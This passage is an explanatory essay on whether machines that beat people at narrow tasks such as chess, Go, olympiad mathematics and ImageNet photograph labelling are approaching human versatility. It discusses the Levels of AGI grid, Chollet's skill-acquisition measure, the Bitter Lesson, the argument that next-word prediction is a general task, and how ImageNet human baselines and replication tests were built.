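# Whether machines that outperform humans on narrow tasks are approaching human-like general versatility

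## What separates being best at one task from being versatile?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise require human thought. Many of its best-known successes came from narrow systems, which can do only one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program, for example, can only play chess. People are versatile, or general, meaning that they can handle many different kinds of task, including ones nobody prepared them for. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic generations ago and at chess in the 1990s, and in the 2020s single programs began to write prose, translate, code and do mathematics. Researchers disagree about how much any of this is progress towards human versatility.

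Aapo Hyvärinen, a professor of computer science at the University of Helsinki who works in computational neuroscience, briefly states the sceptical view in *Painful intelligence* (2022), a book that uses the theory of AI to explain human suffering. In the chapter on vision, *Perception as construction of the world*, Hyvärinen writes that computers can beat people at chess and arithmetic, yet are “nowhere near human performance in visual processing”. A footnote in the first edition acknowledges that AI can outperform people at some well-defined tasks, such as recognising animals in photographs, but adds that such a win usually holds for one kind of input and one kind of task, and leaves the machine far from the versatility of human vision. Hyvärinen cites a 2019 paper on this point by Recht and colleagues, who tested photograph-labelling programs on newly collected pictures. The second edition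 (2024) keeps the quoted sentence.

Vision, for example, feels effortless, and Hyvärinen says computer scientists in the 1970s expected to program it easily. But an eye or a camera receives a flat projection of a solid world, and many different scenes could have produced the same projection. Hyvärinen compares this to being told that two numbers add up to 10 and having to name both. The same cat also produces quite different patterns of light when it stretches, turns round or walks into shadow. Many of AI's successes at recognising objects came from pictures with a single prominent object, and a busy street is harder. These reasons explain why vision is difficult, but experiments are needed to show how far machines have got with it.

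### How a system learns a task

Early AI ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Modern AI relies mainly on machine learning, in which a system learns regularities from large amounts of data. *Summary of “Painful Intelligence”* (Hyvärinen, 2024) describes the usual method as reducing error.

A neural network can learn a narrow task such as telling cats from dogs in photographs. It is a large set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights, or parameters. A photograph enters as a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds them up and passes on a result, until the last units produce an answer. At first the weights are random, and so are the answers. Training means showing the network a picture with a known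 label, measuring how wrong its answer is, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The process repeats with more pictures, often millions of times.

The network's answer to a picture x is f(x, w), where w stands for all the network's weights. Training looks for the w that minimizes the average error between f(x, w) and the correct label y over the training pictures. In a network with many layers, units in the early layers come to respond to edges and bars, and units in the later layers to something like a cat's head, wherever it is in the picture.

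That recipe doesn't cover pictures from outside the collection. If the program trains on people's holiday photographs and then has to work on night-time security camera footage, it faces a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it is given later. Hyvärinen sees this weakness in neural networks generally, describing them as inflexible, as “not general problem-solving machines”, and as not working very well on input from an unfamiliar source.

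Hyvärinen's judgment that neural networks are inflexible applies to brains as well as machines. Hyvärinen makes this point when explaining the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three notched discs in which most people see the sides of a triangle that nobody drew. On this explanation, the brain's visual networks learned from ordinary scenes, so an artificial figure misleads them. The inflexibility of networks therefore cannot by itself explain why people are versatile and machines are not. Hyvärinen's fuller account adds a second system, slow and deliberate reasoning with words and symbols, which is potentially more flexible and works best together with the fast networks.

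Versatility also depends on transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to do better on another, as when a pianist learns the organ quickly. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines narrow AI partly by its lack of this ability.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark score directly measures how well a system does on those problems. It is evidence of versatility only if the problems span many kinds of task and some of them differ from anything in the training data.

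Hyvärinen's verdict is harder to apply to language models. A language model is a neural network that trains on text by predicting the next word of a passage, which sounds as narrow as chess. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, gives a counter-argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. He argues that predicting the next word well requires knowing grammar and a good deal about the world, and that a model that has mastered it can respond to an open-ended range of requests. If he is right, a network may solve only the problem it trained on and still have great breadth, because that problem includes so many others.

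### How well, and over how many kinds of task

Hyvärinen writes that machines see worse than people do, but adds in a footnote that a machine may do better than people at a particular visual task and still lack range. These are different complaints, and people arguing about AI often shift from one to the other. Musser treats level of intelligence and generality as independent dimensions. A Google DeepMind scheme, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) named “Levels of AGI” in *Position*, turns them into a grid. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.

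The rows of the grid grade performance. Level 0 is for things that are not AI. A system at Level 1, “Emerging”, equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. Level 2, “Competent”, requires doing at least as well as half of skilled adults (the 50th percentile). Level 3, “Expert”, requires at least the 90th percentile, and Level 4, “Exceptional”, at least the 99th. A system at Level 5, “Superhuman”, outperforms everyone.

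The table has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. To be placed at a given level in the general column, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at a few.

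| | Range | Performance against people | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Beats everyone | Level 0, narrow |
| Deep Blue (IBM's chess computer of the 1990s) | Chess | At least the 99th percentile | Level 4, narrow |
| Stockfish (a later chess program) | Chess | Beats everyone | Level 5, narrow |
| ChatGPT in 2023 | Many tasks involving language | Near an unskilled person on most, near the skilled median on some | Level 1, general |
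| Average adult | Nearly every kind of task | Near the median on everyday tasks, well below it in most trades | None given; Level 1 or 2, general, by the definitions |

Musser calls pocket calculators superhuman but narrow, which is right about their arithmetic. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 because it is not AI. That placement looks odd because they define Level 0 by the type of machine and every other level by how well the machine performs.

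ChatGPT's rating dates from September 2023, when Morris and colleagues judged language models “Competent” at short essays and simple programming but only “Emerging” at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. No public system had then reached Level 2 in the general column. It is disputed whether later systems have done so.

The average adult is the hardest to place on the scale because the result depends on how many specialised skills the list of tasks contains. Morris and colleagues take their percentiles from adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. An average adult holds a conversation or follows the plot of a film about as well as most people, but would be compared with programmers when debugging a program. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for the median human level on most cognitive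 tasks and equates this with Level 2. But a machine could match the median human at nearly everything and still fall short of Level 2 on a strict reading, because that level is based on the median adult who has each skill.

Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count, whether any are compulsory, or what share a system must pass, though they guess that the share will be very high and probably short of 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. Under their rule about evidence, it is easier to show that a system has not reached a given level than to show that it has. A critic need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Showing that the system has reached the level requires it to pass most of a broad test that keeps growing as testers add new tasks. The critic keeps this advantage at least until the remaining failures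 become so specialised that they stop mattering in practice.

The breadth column has also drawn criticism. It groups AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself three games (chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi), with the calculator. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they proposed five levels instead. *From AGI to ASI* describes a measure that combines both dimensions into a single number. This measure, the Legg-Hutter score, is a system's average performance across all the tasks that a computer could in principle pose. The score rises smoothly and needs no line between narrow and general. However, it is hypothetical, and two systems could earn the same score even if one were passable at almost everything and the other were superb at half the tasks and hopeless at the rest.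 That difference matters most for the question of versatility, so the cruder grid is more useful here.

### Where the term “artificial general intelligence” came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" was in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race between military powers. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. The examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Gubrud did not require such machines to copy the brain or to be conscious, and expected them to be "only roughly anthropomorphic".

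Few people noticed, and a second group invented the term again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought the working title, “Real AI”, was too controversial, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested “Artificial General Intelligence”. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001. The inventor Ray Kurzweil already used “strong AI” for much the same idea. Goertzel disliked the implication that existing systems were weak, since Deep Blue played chess well, and the philosopher John Searle had used the phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

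The definitions changed along with the name. Gubrud's test was whether a machine could take over wherever an operation needs a person. The book's definition required systems that could learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built, which is much closer to versatility. Legg's later version, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, drops the explicit mention of learning and, as Morris and colleagues point out, leaves open which tasks and which people. By 2026 the term had drifted further, and Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who speak of AGI now mean superhuman intelligence or consciousness. Goertzel never took "general" literally. He writes that no real intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others.

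### Human-level and human-like

A machine is human-level at a task when its results match those of people. It is human-like when it gets those results the way people do, or at least makes mistakes where people do. A calculator is far above human level at long division but not at all human-like. Conversely, a vision program that reported the undrawn sides of a Kanizsa triangle would be making a human-like mistake.

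Both DeepMind papers define their target by what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Burnell and colleagues trace this distinction to the vision scientist David Marr. Morris and colleagues observe that the networks behind language models succeed without learning as people do. On this view, a machine could match human versatility while working quite differently from a human.

Calling a machine “human-level” still requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a particular group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the machine. This group is broader than the skilled adults of the 2023 grid and sets a lower bar on tasks that require training in a trade, so a program could meet this baseline on such a task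 and still fall short of the grid's.

Even if results are what count, the pattern of errors affects how much anyone can infer from a test. DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, made pictures of higher quality than most people can draw, and Morris and colleagues rated it "Expert" among narrow systems. It also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and filled signs with nonsense lettering. People who can paint a portrait can also count to five, so nobody hiring a painter checks for that. When a machine reaches human level by an unfamiliar route, its easier abilities have to be tested separately.

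## Does beating people at one task bring a machine closer to doing many?

People who are very good at one hard thing can usually do many others. A chess grandmaster can almost certainly follow a recipe and find the way home, so it is natural to suppose that a machine that beats grandmasters is closer to human versatility. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, listed the abilities that psychologists had found in people playing chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet quotes the list and says researchers assumed a winning program would need all of these abilities.

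The inference has four steps:

1. A machine beats people at a task, such as chess.
2. People need general abilities, such as planning and learning from mistakes, to do that task well.
3. So the machine has those general abilities.
4. It can use them on other tasks, and is therefore closer to human versatility than earlier machines were.

The argument fails at step 3 for Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, which is not how people play and does not help with following a recipe. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can learn other things. Deep Blue's skill came from its engineers and is evidence of their ability to master a new problem, and Chollet thinks such a program is no more intelligent than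 the ink and paper of a written proof.

Even if a machine that beats people at one task is no closer to doing many, a defender can still argue that building it advanced the research. Deep Blue could only play chess, but perhaps its engineers learned something that would help them build broader machines.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, thought this weaker claim usually rests on a mistake too. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy in the 1960s. Calling something a first step assumes that a last step exists and that the path leads there. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

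In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists the same mistake as the first of four fallacies: the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She found that announcements about Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 described each as a step toward more general AI. Like Dreyfus, she expects the obstacle to be common sense, meaning everyday knowledge about the world and the ability to use it in new situations.

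Mitchell's best evidence comes from reading tests. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people on several reading and language benchmarks, and the press announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But many of those benchmarks contained statistical patterns that let a program pick the right answer without the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a program can read, and even weaker evidence that it has broader abilities.

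None of this shows that a particular advance is a dead end. The monkey joke works because everyone knows that trees don't reach the moon, but nobody knows as surely how far AI methods can go. Mitchell's examples include both GPT-3, whose approach OpenAI used to build its later general-purpose models, and Deep Blue, whose chess machinery had no such successors. Dreyfus also wrote in 2012 that there was no reason to think AI was making progress, or was even possible. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't justify that claim, which now looks wrong.

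### How engineers can buy skill

Chollet suggests judging a machine's success by how it gained the skill. Engineers can make a system better at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying training data, but neither necessarily helps it cope with something new. Deep Blue is an example of the first. Chollet's example of the second is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but only at a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to win.

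Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as “a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks”. The scope matters because he doesn't believe in intelligence at every conceivable task; people themselves are hopeless at navigating in four dimensions. For a given task, the definition compares how much the system had to work out for itself with how much information it had to begin with or received in training. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

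value × skill × GD ÷ (P + E)

to the total. Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task, and skill is the level that the system must reach. The other three terms all refer to the shortest computer program that would do the task at that level, which can be called the solution.

P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before any training. E, for experience, is the useful new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. If a system needs the same lesson four times, that lesson counts four times, so E can exceed 1. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing even with both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles every training case perfectly. GD is zero when the training cases cover everything in the test.

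Suppose four players each have to reach the standard of a decent club player at a board game that is new to them. One is a look-up table that lists positions with the correct move for each. Another is a specialised chess program like Deep Blue. The other two are people, one of whom learns four times as slowly as the other. With invented but consistent numbers, and with value and skill set at 1 for every player that reaches the standard, the results might be as follows.

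| Player | Game | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table listing every position | New game | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess program | Chess | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess program | New game | – | – | – | 0 (never reaches the standard) |
| Quick learner | New game | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | New game | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

The look-up table plays perfectly but scores zero because no position in the test is new to it. The chess program scores zero at chess because its engineers built in the whole solution, and zero at the new game because it cannot learn new games. The quick learner starts with some relevant knowledge (that opponents want to win, that pieces stay where players put them), learns the same amount from a few games, and has to work out the remaining 40 per cent of the solution. The slow learner becomes just as good at the game but needs more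 information to do so.

Nobody can run this calculation on a real system, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. It serves instead as a guide to designing tests, and Chollet designed the ARC puzzles with it in mind. It also gives some odd results. An experienced player who picks up a similar game in ten minutes can score lower than a novice who takes a week, because the experienced player started with more relevant knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

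The larger difficulty in judging versatility is that engineers can train a machine for breadth as well as skill. A company could spend heavily to train a machine on ten thousand occupations, and the machine would score low on Chollet's formula. Its customers might still reasonably call it versatile until they needed something outside those occupations. Chollet therefore dislikes benchmarks that merely collect many tasks, since developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare a system for each.

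### What carried over from chess and Go

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the chess match Chollet discussed. Chollet wrote that Deep Blue had taught researchers little or nothing about human cognition, and that its lessons applied only to similar board games. Sutton focused on which researchers had won. Most computer-chess specialists had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but a simpler program that relied on massive search did better. The specialists complained that brute force was not a general strategy.

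Twenty years later much the same thing happened in Go, where programs combined search with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton's bitter lesson is that methods that can use ever more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that depend on researchers' knowledge of a subject. If he is right, a record in one field can be informative about others, provided it came from a method of this kind.

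AlphaZero is the clearest case. Its predecessor AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero learned without them, starting with the rules and random moves, playing against itself, and adjusting its network towards the moves that led to wins. The same procedure produced a champion-level player for each of Go, chess and shogi. Chollet said in 2019 that, as far as he knew, neither program had been used outside board games. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers, after recasting the problem as a single-player game.

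AlphaZero's learning method carried over between chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played Go could not play chess. It was people who applied the method to each new game, and they chose problems with exact rules, a clear score and unlimited practice. Chollet says that under those conditions developers can train a system to whatever level of skill they want. AlphaZero's success was therefore good evidence that the method would work on similar problems, but poor evidence that it would work on a task like running a school.

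Chollet and Sutton also disagree about what to do next. Chollet would build machines with the basic assumptions that infants seem to start with, such as that objects persist and that other creatures have goals. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complicated to build in, and would include only methods for discovering them.

### Whether predicting words is one task or many

Chollet argues that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks that predicting the next word is roughly such a task. In the introduction to his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he recalls that in 2015 his team at Google was building the software that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. They knew that bigger models predicted better, but he thought that expecting one to reason was as naive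 as hoping to reach the moon by climbing a tall enough tree. He says he gave up that view in 2021, when he had an interesting if imperfect conversation with LaMDA, a large next-word predictor.

He argues that some sentences are hard to finish. A system can complete “Humpty” from a memory for stock phrases, but to complete “in stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is”, it needs two facts and a division. In another of his examples, a woman hasn't gone outside for days since her dog died, and the system has to say what her friends decided to do. A good answer depends on what the friends would think she was feeling. Almost any exam question can be written as a sentence to finish, so a perfect predictor of text would have to be able to do every task that a person can do at a keyboard. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas calls language an “AGI-complete” task for this reason. He admits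 that keyboard tasks don't include walking the dog or folding laundry.

A language model has far more text to predict than it has room to store, so training favours methods over the enormous look-up table a sceptic might suspect. Agüera y Arcas discussed the limits of memorisation in an interview with Julien Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*. He said that a child can memorise the products of one-digit numbers, but nobody can memorise all the products of three-digit numbers, so past a certain size we have to store a method instead. The limit on storage is a good reason to expect some general methods in a language model, but it doesn't establish how many there are or how far from the training text they work.

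*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, gives more direct evidence. It emphasises in-context learning, in which a model adapts to instructions or examples in its current input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a user can invent the word “equiantonyms” for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, even though no engineer prepared the model for that request. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call in-context learning a “meta-task” because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training text to any task that someone can describe.

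But they see a real break between narrow systems and general ones, and they don't defend the old inference from success at a narrow task to general ability. They also warn against reading a model's exam results like a person's. Someone who passes a law exam can usually handle related questions, whereas developers often tune a model to the exact kinds of question in the exam. On these points they are closer to Mitchell and Chollet than their paper's title suggests.

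Musser replies that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. In people, then, language is a separate faculty, and mastering it doesn't give a person the other abilities. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, and can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

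The medical cases show that fluent speech is poor evidence of reasoning, because a person can have one without the other. They are weaker evidence against Agüera y Arcas's main argument, which concerns what people write about. Mathematicians may do much of their thinking outside the brain's language areas, but they publish proofs, and a system can better predict the next line of a proof if it can do the mathematics. Researchers would have to test a given model to find out whether it can.

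### Records from general-purpose models

Until recently, most record-holding machines were specialists, like Deep Blue and AlphaGo. But in July 2025, an experimental OpenAI language model reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for school pupils. It worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The programmer Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reproduces the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said the company reached this standard “not via narrow, task-specific methodology” but through general-purpose training.

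Olympiad problems have known solutions, so a model's training text could in principle contain something similar. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that unsolved problems would make a "golden" test, since nobody has written the answers down. Models began passing it in 2026. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reported that in August an internal version of Astra, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September, solved ten problems that had been open for a decade or more. The computer program Lean checked every step of the proofs.

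OpenAI went much further in October, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They solve or make progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by the paid ChatGPT Pro service. The results span algebra, logic, topology and theoretical computer science. Lean checked many of the proofs, and OpenAI says some of the others may contain errors. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians also solved five open problems with the help of an ordinary product, Meta's Muse Spark, using its normal chat window.

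A table of stored answers could not have done this, and engineers could not have built in the solutions, because nobody had them. On Chollet's scale, it goes beyond local generalisation (handling new examples of a familiar task) and looks more like broad generalisation (handling unforeseen problems within one large field). It falls short of extreme generalisation, which means coping with entirely new kinds of task in any field, because even a hard result in topology is within mathematics.

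Developers can also greatly improve a model's mathematical skill through targeted training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker marks them, and training adjusts the weights so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely. This works best where answers can be checked easily and reliably, as with a sum or a program that either runs or doesn't, and developers train their models heavily on such problems. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relays a related caution from the writer Cal Newport about an earlier success, an OpenAI model's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Newport pointed out that OpenAI had tuned the model for long chains of written reasoning. The disproof is still impressive, but it may be a poor guide to how the model performs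 on work that rewards something else.

Correlations between benchmark scores give a rough idea of whether models that do well at one task also do well at others. Among people, a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores on varied mental tests. David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same analysis to language models' scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Among eight models from the year to March 2024, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to specialise models for reasoning, it explained 64 per cent, and the average correlation between benchmarks had dropped from 0.90 to 0.43.

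Samples of eight and four are tiny, and the earlier figure is partly due to newer models being better than older ones at everything. But the change is in the direction we would expect if training on checkable problems improves some abilities much more than others. A good mathematics score may have been a more reliable guide to a model's other abilities in 2023 than it is now.

### When one success is evidence of others

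Deep Blue excelled at chess but could do nothing else, so any claim about its wider abilities had to rest on its chess. Astra belongs to a line of models that could already write, translate and program, though imperfectly, before they could do original mathematics. Researchers can therefore test the range of these models directly instead of inferring it from their theorems. The theorems show that a machine with a wide range of abilities can also be outstanding at some of them.

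Success at one task is good evidence of an untested ability only under fairly strict conditions. The same system must be able to attempt the new task without engineers rebuilding it. Its first success must not have come from stored answers or from preparation for that task alone. And whatever produced that success must also be present in the new task. If a model became good at mathematics by practising against a checker, its success is a reason to expect good work in programming, where it can practise the same way. It is a much weaker reason to expect that the model can tell whether a frightened patient has understood the doctor.

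## Do machines that beat people at labelling photographs see as well as people?

Hyvärinen gives labelling photographs as an example of a task at which a machine can beat people and still be far from human versatility. It is a harder case for sceptics than chess, because people recognise a dog in a photograph with the same eyes and brain that they use to cross a road or find their keys. A machine that matched people at labelling might therefore have picked up some of their other visual abilities too. But researchers took years to establish whether any machine had matched people even at labelling.

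### What “superhuman” meant on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which internet workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million training pictures and 1,000 of the categories, including water bottles, restaurants and 118 breeds of dog. Every picture had one official label, and a program could make five guesses at it. A program's top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the winner's top-5 error at 28.2 per cent in 2010, 16.4 per cent in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won, and 2.25 per cent in 2017, after which the organisers dropped this part of the contest.

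The human score that machines had to beat came from one person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent for an annotator who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500, with 13 example photographs of each category for reference. A second annotator, who had practised less, got 12.0 per cent of 258 pictures wrong. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94 per cent from six combined networks, the first published score to beat 5.1 per cent.

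That lead of 0.16 points meant little. The human figure came from only 1,500 pictures, so it could easily be a percentage point too high or too low. The choice of person mattered even more. If the contest had used the second annotator's score, machines would have been "superhuman" in 2013, when the winning error was 11.7 per cent.

Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. People mostly misidentified the species or breed, or forgot that a category existed. Anyone can see that a komondor is a dog, for example, but few people can name the breed. The networks made no mistakes in 113 categories, but missed 49 per cent of the letter openers and 36 per cent of the restaurants.

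Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) compared people and machines more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They allowed each contestant one answer instead of five, because ImageNet has only five kinds of turtle and five guesses can name them all. They also counted any label that fits the picture as correct, because a photograph of a desk often shows a screen, a keyboard and a mouse as well. Five of the researchers trained themselves as labellers. They wrote a 400-page guide, consulted a dog-show judge and spent a median of 36 hours each on 2,000 pictures. All five scored 3 to 9 points higher than the machines of early 2015. The best model available in 2020 scored 95.5 per cent and the best person 97.3.

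Newer networks then overtook that person. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, tested two on the same 1,000 pictures after rechecking the labels. The networks scored 97.8 and 98.6 per cent, against 97.4 for the best labeller. On the roughly 590 pictures of inanimate objects, the labeller still led the better network by 99.0 per cent to 98.8, a difference of about one picture. “Superhuman” was premature in 2015, but by 2022 it fairly described the best networks at this task.

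### The same test with new photographs

Researchers had been tuning their programs on the same ImageNet test pictures for years, so a high score might have reflected familiarity with those pictures. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test with 10,000 new pictures in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the paper that Hyvärinen cites. They drew photographs with similar upload dates from Flickr, the original source, and gave paid workers the original instructions for choosing among them. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, with 2,000 new pictures.

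Every model did worse on the new tests, with single-guess accuracy falling by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues calculated that the best model's drop on ImageNet, measured with five guesses, was equivalent to losing about five years of progress. But the models stayed in almost the same order. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, the fourth came first, and AlexNet was 64th on both.

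The old score therefore predicts the new one well. On ImageNet the fitted line is

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scored 82.9 per cent on the old test has a predicted score of 71.8 per cent on the new one (1.11 × 82.9 − 20.2). Its measured score was 72.2 per cent.

| Model | Old test | New test | Fall | Line's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 42.5% |
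| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 66.7% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 71.4% |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 71.8% |

A model that gains 10 points on the old test tends to gain about 11 on the new one, so better models lose slightly less between the two. But even if this trend held up to a perfect score on the old test, the score on the new one would be only 90.8.

To explain the fall, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. They imagine an endless supply of pictures of the old kind, on which a model would have some true error rate, and another endless supply of the new kind. The rise in error from the old test to the new one is then the sum of three gaps:

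- **Adaptivity gap:** true error on the old kind of picture, minus error on the old test. This is large if researchers have tuned the model to the particular pictures in the test.
- **Distribution gap:** true error on the new kind of picture, minus true error on the old kind. This is large if the new pictures are harder.
- **Sampling gap:** error on the new test, minus true error on the new kind of picture. This is the luck of the draw.

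Luck can't account for the fall, because with 10,000 pictures it should rarely move a score by more than a point. Tuning is also an unlikely explanation. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from it, so their gains over earlier models should have been smaller on the new pictures, but they were larger. That leaves the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and found that they could recover the old scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate photographs.

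This partly vindicates the contest, because years of competition on one set of pictures did produce networks that were better at labelling photographs. But the scores depended heavily on how people had picked the photographs, so any claim to have passed "human level" by a point or two looks fragile.

### How the new pictures became harder

Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new test as hard as the old one. They matched the pictures by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture fits its label. If 40 per cent of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

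Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. Only about ten workers had rated each picture, so the frequencies were rough estimates. Suppose that an old picture and a new candidate both score 0.75. The old picture belongs to a set that ImageNet's makers had already filtered for quality, so 0.75 is probably an underestimate of its true frequency. The candidate comes from unfiltered search results, many of them poor, so 0.75 is probably an overestimate. If researchers match thousands of such pairs, the new set will be harder even though the measured frequencies agree. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that always land heads, which look just like two-headed coins on those ten flips.

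They also give a simple model of the effect. Under convenient assumptions about how the true frequencies are spread, with n raters per picture, the new test is a blend in which a share n ÷ (n + 4) has the intended difficulty and the rest is as hard as the unfiltered pool. That share is 10 ÷ 14, or 71 per cent, with ten raters and 91 per cent with forty. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but no finite number of raters removes the problem entirely.

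Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old pictures and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured the new ones as slightly easier. After correcting for the difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the average fall of 11.7 points (±1.0) remained unexplained.

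### Pictures with several right answers

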